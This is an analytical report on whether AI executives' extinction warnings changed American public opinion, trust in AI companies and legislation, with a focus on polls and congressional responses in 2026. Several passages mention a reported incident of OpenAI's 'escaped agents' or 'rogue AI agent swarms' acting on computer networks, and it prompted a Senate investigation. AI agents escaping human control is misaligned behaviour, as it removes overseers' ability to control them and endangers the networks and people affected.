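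Brodeur and colleagues' favourable text appeared to reduce support for regulation by 4.2 points, nearly as much as their unfavourable text raised it, although the reduction was not statistically significant. An executive who adds a promise to a warning might therefore cancel out part of the warning's effect. But the unfavourable text also made people gloomier about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, and the favourable text produced no comparable change. The researchers note that the favourable text was mostly about energy-efficient buildings, so it may have been too narrow.

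Engagious also tested an optimistic script, separately from the warnings. Participants doubted its claims about longer lives, more food and a booming economy. If people believe the warnings but doubt the promised benefits, hearing both together would do little to calm them. Amodei's essays may have a different effect, because he describes the benefits at length and gives reasons for them.

On China, some conservative men in the focus groups worried that American rules would restrain only the United States. Most of them concluded that there should be a binding international agreement, not that America should do without rules. Researchers connected with GovAI, an AI governance research group, tested messages about a US–China arms race for a 2019 report, but the experiment was about military AI, not safety rules for companies.

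### What Americans said in September 2026

Public First was the first of several pollsters to survey Americans after Amodei's call to slow down on 12 September. It interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Seventeen percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Asked to choose between two positions, 48 percent said AI was "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

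Other polls offered more choices and found that people generally preferred slowing down to stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported this on 18 September. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Some of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll might have chosen a slowdown if Public First had offered one.

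Support for safety rules was even broader. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This wording mentions one drawback but not others, such as delayed medicines or a Chinese lead in AI. Fewer than half chose caution in the Politico question, which mentioned AI's benefits, though a pause is also more drastic than a safety standard.

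The public seems less worried than politicians about the race with China. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

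Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, though similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Even so, 44 percent of Trump voters in the Politico poll supported a pause.

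In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Executives' warnings about loss of control therefore address the less common fear, although tests before release could help with both.

### Did opinion move after 12 September?

Americans were already uneasy about AI. In an NBC News poll in early March, 57 percent of voters said AI's downsides outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found twice as many pessimists as optimists about AI's long-term effect on society (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). That summer, majorities across the political spectrum told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little about AI.

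Few pollsters asked the same question before and after 12 September. The table sets the September results beside the nearest earlier ones, including an April poll from POLITICO's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) and a March YouGov survey that asked about technology in general.

| Subject | Earlier result | September 2026 | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
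| Effect on daily life | More harm than good, Quinnipiac, March | 53 percent more harm than good, Quinnipiac University Poll | Yes, with little change |
| Pace | 71 percent too fast, Economist/YouGov, May (Tech Newsday) | 64 percent too fast, AP-NORC (Labow) | No, different pollsters |
| Slowing or pausing | 44 percent say AI is developing too quickly, April (POLITICO) | 48 percent prefer a pause, Politico (The Express Tribune) | No, same pollster |
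| Human survival | 41 percent concerned that a technology will end the human race, March (YouGov) | 73 percent concerned that AI could threaten human survival, Quinnipiac University Poll | No |
| Safety rules | About 75 percent want strong regulation, autumn 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | 86 percent support independent standards, Quinnipiac University Poll | No |

The question about daily life is the best comparison, and its result hardly changed. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was lower in September than in May. AP-NORC and YouGov recruit respondents differently, so this is not good evidence of a fall, but it does count against a large rise. The big difference on human survival is also hard to interpret, because YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could* threaten it, which is much easier to agree with.

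The main sign of movement is YouGov's finding that concerns were "rising quickly" by the third week of September. It is plausible that people's general opinion of AI stayed the same while more of them came to see its risks as serious. The executives may have contributed, but several other things were happening:

- OpenAI's escaped agents were in the news. Amodei cited the incident as a reason to slow down, so the same event could have alarmed both him and the public. Quinnipiac's own announcement linked its poll to recent warnings about "rogue AI agents".
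- Worry about jobs had been growing for longer. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026, according to Gallup (2026), and by 13 points among adults under 30.
- The midterm campaign was under way, and Ortutay and Sanders note that data centers had become prominent in major races.
- President Trump opposed a slowdown. This may have made some Republicans less worried and some Democrats more so, which would leave the overall figures looking calmer than the public really was.

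Politico's poll also began one day after Amodei's essay, when many respondents had probably not heard of it. Interviewing the same people again would measure change better. Annenberg could do this with the 1,320 adults in its *AI W38 Topline* (2026), who were interviewed in June and July. Of these, 1,241 had also taken part in the previous survey that winter. Another round could show who changed their minds after September, and it would be especially useful if it asked whose warnings they had heard.

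### Support without priority

People can want regulation without caring enough to vote on it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters surveyed named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two.

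Some of these people may not mean their answer about extinction very seriously, since agreeing with a pollster is easy. Others may think that politicians can't do anything about it, or that they need to pay the rent first. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority.

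AI already ranked low in GovAI's 2019 results. Americans rated harm from AI as no more likely than any of 14 other global risks, including food crises and terrorism, and gave it the second-lowest rating for impact. Since then, executives have warned the public many times, and AI has become a product that most people use. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed five countries in June 2025, people still ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

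Internet searches are a rough measure of public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. They caution that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting political activity. But if the 2023 warnings had made many people want a law, we might expect at least a few more searches for "AI regulation" at the time.

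Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children, then push for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and tests before release. A parent angry about a chatbot and a researcher afraid of losing control of AI could support the same testing law. Trippenbach's team admits that this may fail, because a legislature could respond to the parent by setting an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more.

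## Do the warnings build or damage trust in AI companies?

Communication research suggests that an executive who warns of terrible harm from AI could gain or lose credibility. Speakers often seem more credible when they admit a fault or argue against their own interest, but people often trust a company less if they suspect that its public-spirited message is really an advertisement. In September 2026, most Americans did not call the executives' warnings marketing, but most distrusted the executives anyway.

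### Admitting a fault and arguing against one's interest

Lawyers "steal thunder" when they reveal a damaging fact about their own side before their opponents can. The psychologists Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested this tactic in two mock trials in 1993. In the first, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of a criminal case. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence lawyer revealed it before the prosecutor did. In the second trial, 148 students heard a civil case in which the damaging fact concerned an important witness, who sometimes admitted it himself. In both trials the fact did less harm when the lawyer or witness volunteered it, apparently because this made them more credible.

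However, in a 2003 follow-up by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams, the tactic's benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used it on them.

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how people judge speakers who argue against their own interests. They gave students a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some students read that the candidate had a business background, and others that he was an environmentalist. The audience also varied: he was said to be addressing either the company's supporters or environmentalists. Students thought he was less biased and found him more persuasive when the speech went against his background or his audience's views.

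Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two reasons for doubting a speaker. An audience may suspect knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker's experience has distorted their view of the facts, or reporting bias, meaning that the speaker knows the facts but won't report them honestly. Audiences could suspect AI executives of either. An executive who has spent ten years among people who expect superintelligence might sincerely exaggerate its dangers, while one who privately doubts those dangers might exaggerate them to impress investors.

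### Suspicion of a sales motive

Research on corporate responsibility gives more reason for pessimism. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier found in 2003 that people judged a company more harshly when it would obviously benefit from its good works but claimed to be acting only for the public. People didn't necessarily mind the benefit itself, and admitting both motives reduced the damage.

Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz reported three experiments in 2006 on companies with bad reputations. Supporting a good cause improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, but hurt it when they thought the motives were insincere. People were especially suspicious when the cause was closely connected to the company's business, as when a cigarette maker supports cancer research, and when they heard about the support from the company itself. A company could avoid the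 backlash by spending more on the cause than on advertising its support.

An AI company that pays for safety research and publicises its own warnings resembles the cigarette maker in both respects. On this evidence, people should trust it more if it spends much more on safety than on talking about it, and if its executives openly say they profit from the technology.

### Why AI executives fit neither pattern exactly

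A carmaker that warns its brakes might fail is clearly speaking against its own interest. This is less clear for an executive who warns that AI might end the world, because the warning implies that the product is very powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's power. Listeners who agree have no reason to give the speaker extra credit for honesty. Commentary like Serazio's may also work like the opposing lawyer in the 2003 experiment, who told jurors that the admission was a tactic.

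What an executive asks for also matters. A warning is more obviously against the company's interest when the executive asks for the government to have the power to block the company's own models.

The courtroom comparison is also weak because a defendant who admits an old conviction describes something that is over, whereas an AI executive describes a future danger while continuing to create it. The experiments also compared a defendant's own admission with an opponent revealing the same fact. Many scientists were already warning about AI in 2023, so executives may have gained something by raising the danger themselves, but no opponent was about to expose a secret. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* points out that executives signed that year's extinction statement voluntarily, and describes it as odd that they now seem baffled when the public believes them.

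The research on corporate responsibility doesn't fit perfectly either, since it concerns companies that claim to do good, and a warning is partly an admission of possible harm. A warning is closer to a claim of doing good when the executive adds that their company is the careful one, as in many of the statements since 2015.

No experiment has tested whether these effects carry over to AI executives and their companies. Researchers would need to show people a warning with and without an admission of commercial interest, then measure trust in the company.

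### What Americans thought in autumn 2026

In late September, 74 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Another 21 percent had some trust, and 3 percent had a lot. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI".

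Two weeks earlier, Politico had asked poll respondents why AI leaders were warning that the technology could kill humanity. About half said the leaders genuinely believed it, while 26 percent said the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important, The Express Tribune reported. Landymore (2026) concluded in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that people who doubt the industry's sincerity are a "loud minority".

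The two polls suggest that suspicion of marketing is not the main reason for the distrust. Even if everyone who called the warnings marketing also distrusted the leaders, they would make up only about a third of the people who did. The rest, 48 percent of the public, would distrust the leaders without calling their warnings marketing. By the same arithmetic, roughly a quarter of Americans must both think the warnings sincere and distrust the leaders. These figures assume that the two polls describe the same public, which is a reasonable approximation for surveys taken so close together.

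Politico's question also made people choose between motives that can coexist. An executive could believe the warning and still notice that it helps sales, and some respondents who chose sincerity may have thought both motives applied.

Other polls also found little trust. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reported for the Pew Research Center on 4 December that few Americans have confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. In August, a CNBC poll asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. More than three in four distrusted Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, gives the figures for several others:

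| Executive | Result among adults aged 18 to 34 |
|---|---|
| Alex Karp, Palantir | 81 percent distrust |
| Peter Thiel, investor and Palantir co-founder | 79 percent distrust |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 71 percent distrust |
| Elon Musk | 70 percent distrust |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 69 percent distrust |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 35 percent trust, the highest of the nine |

The ranking suggests that severe warnings don't reliably earn trust. Amodei had already published long essays about AI's dangers in January and June, yet he ranked below Altman and Zuckerberg. The most trusted executive was Nadella, who had once said that he was not at all worried about AGI. But the ranking doesn't show that warnings destroy trust either. Karp and Thiel ranked lowest, and people have other reasons to dislike them, including politics and Palantir's work for armies and governments. Amodei is probably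 less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg, and young people who didn't recognise his name may have chosen "don't trust".

### How people can believe a warning and distrust the speaker

People can believe what AI executives say without trusting them to act responsibly. Politico asked whether executives meant what they said, while CNBC asked whether they would act responsibly. Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, without defining it.

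Believing an executive's warning can be a reason to distrust the company. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in the AI industry partly by asking whether AI's creators could control all current and future versions of their systems. An executive who warns about losing control of AI suggests that they may not be able to, so listeners who think the executive is honest should have less confidence in the company's ability to keep its products safe.

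Listeners may also object to the decision to keep building. Landymore describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned shortly before Amodei's September essay. The researcher said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". He thought his colleagues were sincere, which made their conduct look worse to him. Executives answer that someone less careful would build AI if they stopped, but a listener who rejects that argument will see them as knowingly risking other people's lives.

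People don't have to rely on executives to learn that AI might be dangerous, either. Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio have given similar warnings, and OpenAI's escaped agents were in the news that summer. Someone could accept the danger on that evidence and distrust executives for older reasons. Wilkins blames young people's hostility on concerns about data privacy, the deliberate worsening of popular online services and damage to democracy, none of which has much to do with warnings of extinction.

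### Has trust fallen?

Americans distrusted AI companies well before September 2026. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, conducted between May and July 2023, average trust in the companies behind AI systems was 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint of 4. Trust in governments was slightly lower, at 3.09. The survey came too late to measure trust before the warnings, because Altman had already testified to the Senate and the extinction statement appeared while the survey was under way.

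Trust seems to have declined more recently. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports Gallup's finding that Americans had become less likely in 2026 to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that 31 percent did not trust them at all to do so. But Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, including banks, shops and employers, so a worker who has never heard of Amodei could lose trust because their boss replaced colleagues with software.

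Trust in AI's answers hardly changed over roughly the same period. In March 2026, 21 percent of adults thought they could trust AI-generated information almost all or most of the time, compared with 22 percent in April 2025, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). People may therefore have become warier of AI companies without finding AI's answers less reliable.

Trends in public trust in the leaders themselves are hard to establish because pollsters keep asking different questions. Quinnipiac asked about trust in AI leaders, and Pew asked about technology leaders' concern for the public interest. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked people to rate the leaders of major AI companies. Differences between these polls' results could come from the wording. If Quinnipiac repeats its September question, the results will at least show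 whether trust is rising or falling.

### Trust and support for regulation

Bullock and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on whether distrust is associated with support for regulation. They surveyed 1,099 American adults and measured support for two sets of policies. The first would slow AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The second would ban smarter-than-human AI, the data centers that could train it, and sentient AI.

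They first estimated how trust related to each measure after adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender and politics, then added people's perception of AI's risks. In the table, a value of 0.23 means that people one standard deviation higher in that kind of trust were, on average, 0.23 standard deviations more supportive of the policy. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers typically vary.)

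| Predictor | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI | Slowing AI, with risk added | Banning advanced AI, with risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | 0.49 | 0.59 |

People who trusted AI companies less were more supportive of both slowing AI and bans. Those who scored 1.8 points lower on the seven-point measure of company trust scored about 0.4 points higher on support for slowing AI. This link shrank by about half when the researchers accounted for perceived risk, and the link with bans disappeared. People who distrust AI companies also tend to think AI is more dangerous, and perceived danger is much more closely related to support for strict rules than distrust is.

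If these relationships were causal, a warning that raised perceived risk and company trust by equal amounts would still increase support for slowing AI, because the coefficient for risk is more than three times the size of the one for trust.

Among people with similar levels of trust in AI companies and in AI, those who trust government more want more regulation. Without any adjustments, the main measure of government trust had almost no correlation with support for either policy, and people who reported more trust on the single question that asked about it directly were somewhat less supportive. The positive link appears after adjustment because people who trust the government usually trust AI companies too. The main measure is also partly about competence, since two of its three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

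### A study that points the other way

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked 14,239 people in seven countries whether they agreed that AI "requires regulation". People with high confidence in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with low confidence, but this difference could plausibly be due to chance. A second analysis, which counted people as either supporting regulation or not, found that those with high confidence had about 30 percent higher odds of supporting it, a statistically significant difference.

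*Governing Artificial Intelligence* measured confidence in "technology companies", which could include a phone maker or an online shop, while Bullock and colleagues asked about trust in the creators of AI. The two studies also covered different policies. Someone who trusts a company might agree that AI requires regulation, especially if the company says so itself, and still oppose a ban on its next model. Unlike the American study, the seven-country study didn't adjust for trust in AI systems.

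Some people choose high numbers for almost every question on a questionnaire, which may also explain part of the positive correlation between trust and support for regulation.

The findings are more consistent on who people want to write the rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked people to choose between policy packages. Those with high confidence in technology companies still preferred government authority to company authority, but only slightly, and less than other respondents did. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a similar result from a 2024 study of American adults by David and colleagues, in which people who trusted technology corporations more wanted more self-regulation. Trust may therefore affect whether people would let companies set the rules more than whether they want rules at all.

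### Could distrust lead to binding rules?

If the public trusts AI companies less, it could become less willing to accept their voluntary promises and more likely to demand laws, outside tests and penalties. An executive whose warning damaged the company's reputation might then help bring about the regulation they asked for, though perhaps not on the terms they wanted, because people who distrust the industry have less reason to accept a law it drafted.

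This is only a possibility, because none of these studies changed anyone's trust and measured the effect. Some people may distrust the companies because they already think AI is dangerous. The studies also didn't ask whether respondents had heard an executive's warning, so they can't show that warnings caused the distrust.

Distrust of government could also weaken the effect. Bullock and colleagues collected their data when Joe Biden was president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that by February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Someone who trusts neither the companies nor the government might want strict limits but doubt that any agency would enforce them fairly. Independent testers could appeal to such people, which may partly explain why independent safety standards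 are so popular.

Existing data could help show whether the warnings themselves change trust. The polling company Morning Consult asks people every day whether they trust particular brands, including dozens of AI brands, to "do the right thing" (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). Researchers could compare trust in Anthropic before and after Amodei's essays with trust in an AI brand whose leader said nothing at the time. This would help separate an essay's effect from that of industry-wide news, although Amodei and Altman often made their statements within hours of each other. The surveys reach between 700 and 5,000 people per brand in each country every month. With 700 respondents, trust in a brand would have to change by about five percentage points from one month to the next for researchers to be fairly sure it wasn't chance, compared with about two points with 5,000.

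## Have lawmakers acted on the warnings?

Congress has heard warnings from AI executives since May 2023, but as of 4 December 2026 it has not passed a safety law for frontier AI. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, when many executives were talking more about AI's benefits than its dangers. The European Union began drafting its AI law before ChatGPT existed.

### When an issue becomes law

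In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments act on some issues and ignore others for years. He drew on 247 interviews with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon concluded that an issue is most likely to become law when three conditions coincide:

- Officials see a problem that they think government should solve. A crisis, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme can persuade them.
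- Someone has a workable proposal ready. Specialists often refine one for years before any politician wants it.
- Politicians are willing to act, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or an election has changed who is in charge.

Kingdon called such a moment a policy window and found that it usually closes quickly.

He also distinguished the subjects officials pay attention to from the proposals they seriously consider. Presidents and other prominent people have the most influence over the subjects, while researchers and committee staff have more influence over the proposals. An executive who warns of catastrophe is trying to convince officials that a problem exists, and one who outlines a testing law is also offering a proposal, but in both cases only lawmakers can vote to act.

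Kingdon's account is better for organising past events than for predicting future ones, because after a bill fails, someone can always say that politicians weren't ready. It is therefore important to check the reasons lawmakers themselves gave.

### Altman's first Senate hearing

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 to a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. He proposed an agency that would license developers of models above a certain level of capability and could revoke a developer's licence for breaking safety standards. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

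The senators mostly talked about more familiar harms. Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. He later read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs, and said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't revealed his worst fear.

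That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that would create an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Altman had requested something similar, but Marcus had also asked for a new agency at the same hearing. The Senate never voted on the outline. A separate bipartisan group, formed by the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Little follow-up occurred, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

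### Brussels, Bletchley and the White House

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement to the European Parliament and attributed it to AI developers, academics and experts. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) objects that she praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later. He argues that talk of extinction drew politicians' attention away from documented harms such as discrimination, and points out that the Commission's 2021 documents did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks.

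Von der Leyen's speech shows that the extinction statement had reached the top of European politics. It is weaker evidence that the statement held back regulation, because she also urged the Parliament to adopt the EU's AI Act as soon as possible. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the Act a few months later, but the Commission's best-known proposal to loosen it came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

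The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street in May 2023. In October he quoted the extinction statement in a speech, but said Britain would not "rush to regulate". A week later he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It did not bind the signatories to any specific rule. Price (2024) noted in *Big bang, low bar* that existential risk had reached "some surprising tables" before the summit, including those of the White House and Downing Street.

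President Joe Biden went further than Sunak. At a White House meeting in May 2023, he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". On 30 October he signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order roughly matched Altman's request in February for government "insight" into large training runs. But officials had other sources of advice and alarm. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

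In Kingdon's terms, politicians in 2023 accepted that there was a problem, but American proposals were new and Congress was divided. Biden could issue an order without Congress, so his successor could undo it the same way.

### The change of message in 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

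Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May to testify before the Commerce Committee at a hearing about winning the AI race. Its chair, Ted Cruz, argued that the United States would beat China through innovation and that European-style rules would get in the way. Altman, who had proposed licences two years earlier, now opposed requiring government approval before a release. He still accepted some federal rules but thought 50 sets of state rules would be a burden. He also talked at length about chips, data centers and energy.

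Trump had abandoned Biden's approach before Altman testified, so Altman's milder message can't have caused the change. Altman may have adapted to it, or he may have changed his mind about licences for other reasons.

Not all Republicans wanted to leave AI unregulated. That summer, Trump's allies tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the effort to remove it, said states needed to be able to protect children and musicians until Congress passed its own laws, and human extinction was not the main argument for removal.

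### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that it covered models based on their size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement.

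The group's report appeared in June 2025 and became the basis for SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

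California met all three of Kingdon's conditions. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, had spent well over a year revising his proposal. Democrats controlled the legislature, and the governor had commissioned the advice that the new version relied on.

The academics' report cited AI companies' own safety tests, which had found that models were becoming more capable of helping novices make biological weapons. These narrower warnings may be more useful to someone drafting a law than speeches about the end of the world, because they describe a particular danger that developers can be required to measure and report.

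Trump also opposed the state laws. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Congress before and after 12 September 2026

By September 2026, Congress had many AI proposals. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that later became the FRONTIER Act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce another bill the following week.

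The alarm in Congress began before Amodei's essay of 12 September called for a slowdown, so the essay can't have caused it, although it may have prolonged it. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, the researcher who gave up his job and shares at Anthropic, posted his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. One Republican wanted a special session on AI.

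Incidents also prompted lawmakers to act. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's escaped agents in early September. He and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. They argued that incidents involving "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what such systems could do to computer networks (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This is the pattern Kingdon described, in which a crisis revives an existing proposal.

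In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears of extinction overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He added that they should slow down if they wanted to. Johnson thus used the executives' request for a slowdown as a reason for the government not to intervene. He also feared that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Republican Senator Thom Tillis disagreed with Trump's dismissal of the danger but still wanted industry to design the rules before Congress wrote some of them into law.

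Some Democrats also had doubts. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject.

Even lawmakers who wanted a law doubted that Congress could pass one soon. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Democratic senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press. Republican senator Rick Scott pointed out that Congress hadn't passed a budget. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on three senators' proposals, which ranged from a compulsory shutdown mechanism to a ban on superintelligence. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess until after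 the November elections. Many Democrats were already treating AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to control at least one chamber.

The election probably delayed a vote in September. It also gave Democrats control of Congress, so they will write the next bills after they take over in January 2027.

### Trump's shift on guardrails

Trump dismissed the danger most forcefully on 14 September, when he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post that day, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He was suspicious of the request because it went against the leaders' own interest, which many people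 would take as a sign of sincerity.

By early November Trump sounded more flexible. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards, though it was unclear how strong those would be, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

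The change was smaller than these two statements suggest. On 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", while complaining that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). His stated reason for caution in both September and November was that he didn't want to lose to China. The November interview also came just after his party's election defeat, which gave him a new reason to talk about working with Democrats.

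Trump's administration has acted without a new law. It reached a voluntary agreement with the companies in late September, and its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted a more reliable process. These measures resemble some of the executives' requests, but a president can drop informal measures as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

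### The rejection of global rules

President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. He said he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international safety standards the next day. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, based his case for action on their testimony. He told the Council that the technology leaders were saying "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster", and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right" (AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global institutions. He wanted allies to share in the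 technology's benefits.

This exchange is the clearest example of how executives' descriptions of AI as both dangerous and valuable can support opposite policies. Miliband cited the danger to argue for common rules, while Trump and Kratsios cited the value to argue against them.

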